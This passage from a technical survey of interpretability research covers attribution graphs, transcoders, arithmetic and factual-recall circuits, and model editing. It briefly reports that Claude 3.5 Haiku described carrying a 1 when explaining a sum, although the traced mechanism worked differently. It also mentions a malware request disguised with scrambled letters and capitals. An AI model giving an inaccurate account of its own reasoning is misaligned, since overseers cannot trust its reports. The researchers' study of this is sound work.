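where $W_{\text{dec},i}^{l}$ joins all the output vectors of feature $i$. The tanh function levels off for large values, so the penalty comes close to counting the active features and does little to weaken the strong ones. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with about 88 active on each token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figures were 30 million, 235 and 21.7%.

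The replacement model uses the CLT in place of every MLP. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's top next-token prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to leave out trivial cases. The 50% measures how often the predictions agree, not the share of prompts that the method explains.

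The team therefore builds a more exact substitute, the local replacement model, for the prompt under study. They record the attention patterns and normalisation denominators from the original model's run and hold them fixed. At each layer and position, they add an error node that supplies the part of the MLP's output the CLT did not reconstruct. The activations and logits now match the original model's exactly.

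With these quantities fixed, each feature's input is a linear function of the earlier features. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every path from the output vectors of $s$ to the input vector of $t$ that passes only through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. Suppose $s$ has a strength of 4 and reaches $t$ through one head, whose attention weight is 0.5. After the head's output-value matrix has transformed the vector from $s$, its dot product with the input vector of $t$ is 1.5, and the normalisation divides the result by 2. The edge is then 4 × 0.5 × 1.5 / 2 = 1.5. All the edges into $t$ add up to its value before JumpReLU, and a single backward pass from $t$ gives all of them. Edges also run from token embeddings and error nodes, and they end at features or at output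 logits. Error nodes have no incoming edges.

The edges in an attribution graph are exact for the local replacement model, whereas attribution patching only estimates effects in the original model. But the replacement model holds attention fixed and the original does not, so an exact edge can still be a poor guide to the effect of changing a feature in the original.

### Pruning, grouping and checking

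Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is now the matrix of scaled edges, then

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

adds up the influence of each node on every other along paths of all lengths. Suppose a logit receives +3 from feature F and −1 from feature G, which become 0.75 and 0.25. F gets half of its input from a token embedding and half from an error node, while G gets 80% from the embedding and 20% from the error node. The embedding's influence on the logit is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.575, and the error node's is 0.425. The share that comes from embeddings, here 0.575, is the graph's replacement score.

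Pruning removes the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output. The next table shows the effect on a graph for another acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from tokens and features, with anything removed counted as error.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
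| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The analyst then groups similar features by hand into supernodes. Three features in the "DAG" graph respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter matters on this prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues drew them as one box. They also tried automatic grouping, but no method could produce all the groups they needed. The finished diagram has a path from each of the three words to features for its initial, then to features that promote "DAG". "National" has little influence, and the team suspects this is because it mainly affects attention patterns.

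To check the diagram, the researchers intervened in the original model. They reversed the sign of every feature in a supernode over a chosen range of layers, then measured the other supernodes and the output. Suppressing the features for any of the three words weakened the features for its initial. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features that promote words beginning with "DA". The results support the paths in the diagram, but the test was lenient. The researchers changed all the features in a supernode at once and, for each supernode, used the range of layers that lowered the "DAG" logit most. They also kept attention patterns fixed, as in the graph, so the test could not detect effects that act by changing those patterns.

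Broader checks gave mixed results. The graph's estimate of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. When the team made the same change in both the original model and the local replacement model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8). The differences grew substantially from layer to layer, so longer paths are less certain than short ones.

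Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour their hand-made diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem. The scores above describe the graph before anyone selects and groups its nodes. The simplified diagrams have no figure comparable to the 87% that Wang and colleagues measured for their circuit of heads.

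### What a graph can miss

Error nodes sometimes hide the mechanism completely. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, disguising the request with scrambled letters and capitals, and the model refused. Almost every node at the disguised words was an error node, so the team could not trace what had activated the refusal features. In a joint review by Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that errors block the important paths in many graphs.

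Attribution graphs also leave a gap by holding attention patterns fixed. On the prompt about Aunt Sally, the graph connects "Sally" in the text directly to "Sally" in the output and omits the attention step that Kamath and colleagues later traced.

A graph also leaves out inactive features, even if the model's answer depends on them being inactive. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar people suppress them. Researchers found this by comparing pairs of prompts about known and unknown people, such as Michael Jordan and the invented "Michael Batkin", and focusing on features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. Without this comparison, an analyst would have to choose among millions of inactive features.

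Features can also be narrower than the concepts an analyst has in mind. The team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Each "during" feature covered only some of the prompts, and the features in larger CLTs were narrower. This is called feature splitting. Grouping features by hand hides the problem on one prompt, but another prompt may activate a different part of the group.

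### From one prompt to an algorithm

Lindsey and colleagues describe an attribution graph as an execution trace, a record of what a program did on one input. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without showing how it adds numbers in general. Hanna and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to combine graphs from many prompts into one mechanism.

Ameisen and colleagues tried to find general connections directly from the CLT's weights. The virtual weight between features $s$ and $t$ is the dot product of everything $s$ writes before the layer of $t$ with the input vector of $t$:

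$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{l_s \le l < l_t} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,\,l},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle .$$

This number is the same on every prompt. But millions of features share one residual stream, so many pairs have large virtual weights by accident, including pairs that are never active together. When the team listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many had no clear relation to games. They therefore weighted each connection by how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

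$$V_{st}^{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st} .$$

This weighting removed many of the unrelated connections, but it can also remove real ones. If $s$ always prevents $t$ from becoming active, the two are never active together and the weighted value is 0. The weighting can also turn a tiny virtual weight into a strong connection. The unweighted values were easier to interpret when the team looked only at features involved in addition.

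Transcoders can also obscure a general pattern by replacing it with many special cases. Lindsey and colleagues point to evidence that some models arrange numbers along a helix and use this shape to add them. Attribution graphs of addition instead contain features that respond to particular combinations of digits. The transcoder's training objective favors reproducing the MLP's output with few active features and does not require preserving the shape of the original representation.

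Cross-layer features have a similar drawback. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with an ordinary transcoder at each layer contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT replaced the chain with features in the first layer, which made the graph easier to read. But in the per-layer version, Copenhagen and Denmark features also reinforced each other across layers. If this happens in the original model too, the CLT graph doesn't show it.

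### Do SAE features beat raw dimensions?

The second track of MIB tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable. The researcher writes a simple causal model of the task and chooses a variable in it, such as the carried 1 in addition. The method selects part of an activation as the variable's likely location. Mueller and colleagues then swap that part between two prompts and check whether the output changes as the causal model predicts. For example, 17 + 25 involves a carry and 30 + 47 does not, so swapping the carry from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of swaps that produce the predicted output.

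Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses the causal model to learn new directions for the variable. Three other baselines use a learned mask to select among directions fixed in advance: raw dimensions, principal components (the directions of greatest variation) or SAE features. The last baseline swaps the whole activation. The table gives the average score across layers, with the best layer in brackets. "Answer position" is where the right answer appears in an easy science question, and "country" is the country a city belongs to.

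| Units swapped | Carry, Gemma-2 2B | Carry, Llama-3.1 8B | Answer position, Llama-3.1 8B | Country, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 31 (35) | 54 (65) | 74 (84) | 58 (64) |
| Selected raw dimensions | 33 (43) | 47 (58) | 69 (82) | 53 (59) |
| Selected principal components | 32 (44) | 37 (56) | 72 (83) | 48 (54) |
| Selected SAE features | 32 (44) | 38 (55) | 55 (67) | 50 (57) |
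| Whole activation | 29 (35) | 35 (45) | 47 (72) | 47 (53) |

The carry scores are weak evidence about the methods. Mueller and colleagues consider the Gemma-2 results no better than chance and see only faint signs of success in Llama-3.1. The models may not use a carry at all, in which case no choice of units could find one. The other variables give a clearer comparison. MIB compares SAE features with raw dimensions in 16 combinations of model and variable, including those with the carry, and the SAE features had the lower average score in all of them. Mueller and colleagues note that this agrees with AxBench, a benchmark for steering models, in which SAEs performed poorly against simple baselines.

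DAS was expected to beat SAEs because it was the only method that learned its directions from the causal model. The comparison between SAE features and raw dimensions is more damaging to SAEs, because the same kind of mask selected both. Still, MIB measures how well a method finds a variable that someone has already proposed. Lindsey and colleagues value SAEs and attribution graphs mainly for suggesting hypotheses that researchers would not have thought of, which they can then test with supervised methods. MIB doesn't measure that use, but its results give no reason to prefer SAE features once the hypothesis is known.

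### Circuits made of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* questions whether circuits need learned features. Earlier comparisons between SAEs and "neurons" often treated the dimensions of the MLP's output as the neurons. The paper instead uses the MLP's hidden neurons, before the second matrix mixes them. The nonlinear function acts on each hidden neuron separately, but not on each output dimension, so training can favor aligning concepts with single hidden neurons.

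The researchers tested this in Llama 3.1 8B on the subject-verb agreement benchmark, keeping the units with the highest attribution scores and mean-ablating the rest. Circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output dimensions, but somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Switching from integrated gradients to RelP eliminated the remaining difference in size. RelP holds the attention weights, the normalisation denominators and part of each neuron's activation function constant, then halves the gradient wherever two activations are multiplied. It needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients needed ten in these experiments.

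With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness. Ablating only those neurons also removed almost all of the model's preference for the right verb form. Hidden neurons leave no reconstruction error and require no extra training, so they avoid two of the main drawbacks of transcoders.

A small circuit can still be hard to understand. The benchmark measures how few units reproduce the behaviour, and a neuron that helps with agreement may do other things elsewhere. The circuits also need many connections. When edges were selected as well as neurons, the circuit needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. On a question about a state capital, the method returned 257 neurons, and the researchers selected 23 of them by hand because their descriptions were meaningful. They call the number of neurons a limitation and say that their later system, ADAG (2026), largely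 addresses it by automating the whole process.

The finding is also compatible with Ameisen and colleagues' comparison, in which CLTs did much better than neurons, because they set weakly active neurons to zero. The newer neuron paper keeps every neuron's exact value and ranks neurons by their effect on the output. According to that paper, nobody had previously tested CLT-style graphs with intact neurons in place of the CLT.

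### Open-source tools and newer versions

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced circuit-tracer, an open-source library by Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two participants in the company's fellowship programme. The library needs only a prompt, a model and a set of transcoders to make an attribution graph, and it works with models of up to 14 billion parameters. Users can also make graphs on the website Neuronpedia without writing code.

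Hanna and colleagues used the library to repeat an experiment on language in Gemma-2 2B. The model normally continues "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" in Spanish. The attribution graph for this prompt contained separate groups of features for basketball and for Spanish. When they set the Spanish features to −2 times their usual values, the model continued in English and still wrote about basketball. The library has also been used to reproduce graphs for two-step factual questions.

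Graphs have also helped researchers find less familiar mechanisms. Lindsey and colleagues describe features in Llama-3.2 1B that track where clauses end. In "Because the suspect changed the file", "the file" could be what the suspect changed or the subject of the next clause. Intervening on these features changed how the model continued the sentence. In general, though, the groups found less striking mechanisms in small models than Anthropic had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

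On GPT-2, cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) gave better replacement scores than per-layer transcoders of similar size, but per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse and were easier to train. One attempt to make a set of transcoders behave more like the full model reduced the KL divergence between their output distributions from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. Matching the model's output more closely did not make the graphs more complete.

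Newer tools add the attention computation that the first graphs left out. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes graphs for Qwen3-1.7B based on work by the OpenMOSS group. They combine transcoders for the MLPs with a sparse substitute for attention called LORSA. For each LORSA feature, the tool lists the pairs of query and key features that contributed most to where it attends. An analyst can therefore trace a path back through an attention step and see why the model attended to a particular position.

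Another approach is to train the model itself to be sparse. Lin and colleagues released a viewer for one such model, an OpenAI transformer trained only on Python code. Users can follow connections between individual MLP neurons and residual stream channels, though Lin and colleagues warn that the viewer is not yet fully validated for research. Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim set single weights in the same model to zero and try to write a rule that predicts when each weight matters. A sparse model needs no transcoder and so has no error nodes, but, as with sparse attention, its circuits may differ from those of ordinary models.

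## Circuits for comparing and adding numbers

Several groups have studied how language models compare and add numbers. Some used neurons as their units and others used transcoder features, so comparing their results shows whether different methods lead to the same account. Attention heads chose the answer in the name task, but in comparison and addition they mostly bring the numbers to the last token, and MLP layers work out the result.

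### Greater-than in GPT-2 small

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit number above 32 makes sense. They generated 10,000 sentences from 120 nouns for things that have a duration. GPT-2's tokeniser keeps frequent years such as 1700 as single tokens, so they used only years that it splits into a pair of two-digit tokens.

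A logit difference compares one right answer with one wrong one, but here many answers are right. The team therefore added up the probabilities $p_y$ of all years after the start year $s$ and subtracted the probabilities of the others:

$$\text{probability difference} = \sum_{y > s} p_y - \sum_{y \le s} p_y .$$

The model averaged 81.7%. Its probabilities jumped just after the start year and fell 15 to 20 years later, which probably reflects how long wars and pilgrimages last in the training text.

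The counterfactual prompt changed the last two digits of the start year to 01. A component that normally promotes years after 32 then promotes years after 01, many of which are wrong. Hanna and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the logits, and found that MLP layers 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the largest direct effects. An MLP cannot read other positions, so they looked for heads that bring it the start year. They found that head 9.1 supplies MLP 9, and six heads in layers 5 to 8 supply MLP 8.

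These heads attend to the start year and write a vector that raises the logit of that year above that of every other token. MLPs 9 and 10 then raise the logits of all later years, while MLP 11 raises those of roughly the next 50. MLP 8 affects the logits mainly through later layers. The table shows how much performance fell when the team patched each layer's direct path to the logits or its paths through later MLPs.

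| Layer | Direct path | Paths through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% |

To test the whole circuit, they fed the original prompt through the circuit's paths to the logits and the counterfactual prompt through every other path. The probability difference was 72.7%, which they report as 89.5% of the original. Swapping the two prompts gave −36.6%, so the model favoured wrong years. Unlike the test of the name circuit, this one also replaced the MLP layers outside the circuit.

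A neuron always writes the same vector, scaled by its activation. A neuron that promotes years above 60 can do so more or less strongly, but it can't move the boundary to 32, so no single neuron can compute greater-than. In MLP 10, the summed contributions of the ten most important neurons gave a rough version of greater-than, and including more neurons made the boundary sharper.

How the neurons use their input is less clear. When Hanna and colleagues projected the vectors entering the MLPs onto two principal components, the vectors lay in order of start year. Removing those two dimensions barely changed performance, even though the ordering looks useful for comparing numbers. Even removing all linearly readable information about the start year from the heads' outputs lowered the probability difference only to 64.7%.

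The circuit also accounts for some mistakes. GPT-2 small wrongly continues "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17" with years after 32, using the same circuit. Given "1732 is smaller than 17", the model predicts 32 and relies on other heads and MLPs, even though the circuit could handle this prompt. The team places the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and general arithmetic. The MLPs could be looking up memorised lists of later years, but the model applies them in varied contexts. On prompts about price ranges, for example, the circuit alone recovered 88.9% of performance.

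### The same task in transcoder features

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* (2025) analyses the same behaviour with a cross-layer transcoder of 589,824 features. The researchers built an attribution graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and selected the features with the strongest edges to the ten leading answers. They then varied the start year and calculated which answers each feature promoted. The table describes some of the features they chose to show.

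| Start years for which the feature contributes | What it promotes |
|---|---|
| Almost any | Years above 60 |
| 6 to 14 | Years from 10 to about 30 |
| 11 only | Years around 11 |
| Below 27 | Low years, including wrong ones |
| Odd years | Even years |

The last feature is surprising, because an even year is no more likely to be correct than an odd one. In ordinary text, the feature is most active just before the second half of a contrast, as in "pros and cons", and Goodfire interprets it as a general representation of opposites. It ranked sixth of 146 features by attribution for the answer 20, but attribution does not establish that the feature changes the model's answers.

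Both analyses found many parts that each influence the answer crudely and work only in combination. Hanna and colleagues' neurons respond across a wide range of start years, while several of the transcoder features are narrower and resemble entries in a table. Some of this difference comes from how the features were selected, since those chosen on a prompt about 1711 are likely to include features specific to 11. Lindsey and colleagues think the penalty on active features during the transcoder's training also contributes.

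In ordinary text, the feature that promotes years above 60 is most active before the largest year in a passage, as a greater-than feature should be. But its direct contributions hardly depend on the start year, so it promotes 62 even when the start year is 90. Goodfire's researchers suggest that looking at one feature at a time misses how features interact.

### Addition on a clock face

The most complete account of addition is for a much smaller network. In 2023, Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues used the weights of a one-layer transformer to work out how it performs modular addition. The network represents each number by its position on several circles and adds two numbers by combining their angles, a method that later researchers named the Clock algorithm.

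On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The network doesn't store the angles themselves, only their cosines and sines. Two identities give the cosine and sine of the sum:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta, \qquad \sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta .$$

For 9 + 5, these come to 0.5 and 0.87, the position of 60°, or 2 o'clock. To choose an answer, the network can score each candidate by the cosine of its angle from the sum. The right answer scores 1, but 3 o'clock scores nearly as much, 0.87. On a second circle, where each hour covers 150° instead of 30°, the right answer still scores 1 but 3 o'clock scores −0.87. Adding the two scores gives 2 for the right answer and at most 1 for any other.

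Other one-layer transformers learn the Pizza algorithm. It averages the two positions on the circle, which gives a point halfway between the two angles, and the MLP then doubles the angle. Finding circles in a model is therefore not enough to show that it uses the Clock algorithm.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied how language models trained on general text do arithmetic. They used four models, mainly Llama3-8B, and prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in which each number and the answer fit in one token. Activation patching identified a few attention heads that each copy one number or the operator to the last token. The middle and late MLP layers then produce the answer at that position. A linear classifier could read the answer from the last token from layer 16 onwards, but not earlier.

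The circuit's faithfulness was 0.96 with everything outside it mean-ablated. This score is based on the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit, so it can be high even when the circuit answers wrongly. For example, logits of 19 for the right answer and 20 for a wrong one give a ratio of 0.95.

The team then found that about 200 MLP neurons per layer, roughly 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. Most responded to a simple numerical pattern. One neuron was active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the logits of those results, including 158 for 226 − 68. Others responded when the first number was even or fell within a certain range. A program matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule, counting a match when more than 60% of the prompts overlapped. Nikankin and colleagues call the mechanism a bag of heuristics, because many independent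 rules each raise the right answer's logit a little.

If this is correct, ablating a rule's neurons should mainly harm the prompts the rule applies to. Ablating all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on those prompts from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and did less harm to other prompts. Ablating neurons from several rules that applied to the same prompt had a larger effect. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating 25 such neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero, even early in training.

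More heuristic neurons applied to the prompts that Llama3-8B got wrong than to those it got right, but together they raised the right answer's logit slightly less. The team had expected wrong answers to occur where too few heuristics applied.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more orderly mechanism in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They used sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A Fourier transform of GPT-J's representations of numbers showed strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. There was also a direction along which larger numbers lay further out. They combined these in a generalised helix, and added a period of 100:

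$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\right]^{\top},$$

where the fitted matrix $C$ turns these nine values into a residual stream vector.

To test the fit, they changed the first number in the prompt and patched in a vector for the original number. For each way of producing that vector, the table gives the largest rise in the original answer's logit at any layer of GPT-J.

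| Task | Actual activation | Helix | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| $a \div 5$, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |

The helix preserves most of what the model uses for addition and subtraction, but less of what it uses for multiplication and division. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility doesn't explain the result.

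In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token. MLPs 14 to 18 produce a helix for $a + b$, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into the answer's logit. The inputs to individual neurons support this order, since they vary mainly with $a$ and $b$ separately in the earlier MLPs and with $a + b$ in the later ones. Replacing the inputs to the most important 1% of neurons with fitted waves kept about 75% of the performance those neurons gave with their real inputs.

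Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the Clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the step that turns the two helices into one. This step matters most for their conclusion because a model that represents every number as a helix will probably represent its answer as one too, whatever method produced it.

### One sum, two accounts

Anthropic researchers used Ameisen and colleagues' attribution graph method to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer. Its features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path computes the last digit. Its "lookup table" feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95.

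The helix account reaches the same answer with angles.

| Part of the calculation | Helix | Lookup features |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | Period 10: 216° + 324° = 540°, the same as 180°, which stands for 5 | 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5 |
| Size | Period 100: 129.6° + 212.4° = 342°, which stands for 95 | About 36 and about 60 give about 92 |
| Combination | 95 agrees best with both angles | 95 is the number near 92 that ends in 5 |

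In the helix account, the circle with period 100 would be enough in a model without noise. But 94 and 95 are only 3.6° apart on that circle, so a small error could confuse them. They are 36° apart on the circle with period 10, but 85 and 95 fall at the same point there, so the model still needs the circle with period 100.

Neither account involves carrying a 1, which is consistent with the MIB benchmark finding only weak evidence of a carry variable in Llama-3.1 8B. But when the Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had found the answer, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do them separately.

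The lookup feature also works outside plain sums. It was active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year 1995. The model can calculate this by adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected.

### Whether the accounts conflict

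Differences between models explain only part of the disagreement, because Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and so did Nikankin and colleagues. The prompts also differed. Nikankin and colleagues covered four operations and answers up to 1,000 in Llama3-8B, while Kantamneni and Tegmark concentrated on addition below 100.

The two teams also measured neurons at different stages. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to the neurons' inputs, and Nikankin and colleagues classified the neurons after the activation function. Suppose a neuron receives the following input for a sum $s$, and outputs it if it is positive and 0 otherwise:

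$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi (s-5)}{10}\right) - 0.9 .$$

The neuron's input is a smooth wave that equals 0.1 for sums ending in 5 and −0.09 for sums ending in 4 or 6, so the neuron is active only when the last digit is 5. The neuron would count as part of a helix in one study and as a last-digit heuristic in the other.

Researchers still disagree about how the parts fit together. A Clock algorithm applies one formula to every pair of numbers, whereas a bag of heuristics could have good rules for some pairs and poor ones for others. Nikankin and colleagues contrast Llama3-8B's errors with the reliability of a real algorithm, but a noisy version of the Clock algorithm would also make errors, so imperfect accuracy doesn't settle the disagreement. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), which traces the intermediate steps by swapping numbers and operators between prompts, still describes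 a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

The lookup features may also come partly from the transcoder, which Lindsey and colleagues warn can "shatter" geometric structure. For example, placing last digits on a circle takes only two coordinates, but both are nonzero for most digits. Giving each digit its own feature takes ten features, with only one active at a time. Because the sparsity penalty applies only to active features, training favours the ten separate ones. The penalty could likewise turn a single rule for combining two circles into a table of digit pairs.

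Replacing one lookup feature changed the answer as expected, so these features still have some use. However, the replacement would also have worked if the feature stood for one position on a circle. The evidence for helices comes from other models, so this criticism remains untested for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Goodfire proposes studying how such geometric representations change when a sparse transcoder replaces the original computation.

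### Carrying in longer sums

These models treat a short number as one token and give the answer in one step. But models that write longer answers digit by digit start with the leftmost digit, so they have to account for any carry from columns they have not yet written. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B with 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers.

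They propose that the model tracks a continuous quantity called the carry potential. If $r_j$ is the sum of the digits in the column $j$ places to the right, then

$$\Phi = \sum_{j \ge 1} \frac{r_j}{10^{j}}, \qquad \text{carry} = \lfloor \Phi \rfloor .$$

In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11. The potential for the hundreds digit is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1. The hundreds column adds up to 5, and adding the carry gives 6, the first digit of the answer, 651.

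On their account, the model estimates $\Phi$ with random noise and then rounds down. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a potential of 1.51 will almost always be rounded correctly, but the estimate for a potential of 1.95 will exceed 2 about 31% of the time, making the digit one too high. Wen and colleagues report that errors do become more common as the potential approaches a whole number.

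In the final layer, the activations formed groups by output digit and, within each group, by carry. The activations changed gradually with the potential along the paths between groups, and most errors fell in the gaps between groups. Small classifiers could decode both the correct digit and the model's wrong digit from the same vector. The team used decoded column sums and potentials to detect inconsistencies and correct many of the model's errors.

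This evidence shows more clearly that the information is present than how the model uses it. In GPT-2 small, the start years were also neatly ordered, but the order seemed to matter little when researchers removed it. Changing the potential inside Qwen3-4B while leaving the column sum unchanged would test whether the model rounds the potential to choose the carry.

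## Circuits for facts, multiple choice and planning

To complete "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle", a model has to recall the fact from its weights, whereas it can work out a sum from the numbers in the prompt. Researchers who study factual recall therefore want to know which weights store a fact as well as which activations carry it.

### Tracing a fact to a layer

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing to look for these activations. They added noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle", and then restored activations at chosen layers and positions. On 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability for the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token, at layer 15 of 48, raised it by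 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at the same token raised it by up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs raised it by 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

To test the role of the MLPs, Meng and colleagues restored the residual stream at the subject's last token while holding that token's MLP outputs at their noisy values. Restoring an early layer had little effect, because the information could no longer pass through the middle MLPs. Restoring a later layer helped about as much as before. They proposed that the middle MLP layers respond to the subject by adding its memorised properties to the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers copies these to the prompt's last token.

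If they were right, changing the weights of one middle MLP layer should change the fact. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the layer's second matrix $W$ as a memory that returns a value $Wk$ for each key $k$. The key $k_*$ for the Space Needle is the average of the layer's hidden activations at the end of the name, after various random openings. The team then searched for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", and changed the matrix to

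$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*},$$

where $C$ records how keys vary over a sample of Wikipedia text. The new matrix returns exactly $v_*$ for $k_*$. If $C$ were the identity matrix, every key at right angles to $k_*$ would return the same value as before. On 10,000 test facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. On a harder set of false statements, the edits carried over to other wordings and left other subjects mostly alone, whereas rival methods did only one or the other.

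### Where edits succeed

The success of ROME seemed to confirm the tracing results. If tracing finds the weights that store a fact, edits to that fact should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by tracing 652 facts that GPT-J knew and editing each one at several layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

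Tracing effects did not predict edit success. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts had their largest tracing effects in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet editing layer 6 changed them too.

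Part of the reason may be that ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of connection when they used other editing methods and when they scored edits on paraphrases and similar subjects. They also tried editing tasks that were closer to tracing, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The task most like tracing was making the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject, and even there tracing explained only about 3% more of the variance.

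Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what several other layers add to the residual stream. If so, tracing identifies where activations carry a fact, while editing depends on where changing the weights has the most influence. Tracing was still informative about token position, since ROME works better at the subject's last token than at other tokens. But a successful edit is poor evidence that the edited layer stored the original fact. The tracing peak is also uncertain, because Zhang and Nanda found a much weaker one when they replaced the subject with another name instead of adding noise.

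### How attention retrieves the answer

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how information moves from the subject to the answer in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The models complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". The researchers blocked the last token's attention to the subject in several neighbouring layers at a time, which lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60% in the middle and upper layers. Blocking its attention to the rest of the prompt lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. The last token therefore seems to receive the relation ("is owned by") first and information about the subject afterwards.

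To see what information the subject's last token carried, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens there and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. In the upper layers, nearly half of these tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", they included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". The researchers call this buildup of related information subject enrichment. Zeroing ten early MLP layers at that position lowered the share of related tokens by about 88%, while zeroing attention layers lowered it by less than 30%. The 88% figure may overstate the MLPs' role, since zero ablation also disrupts later layers.

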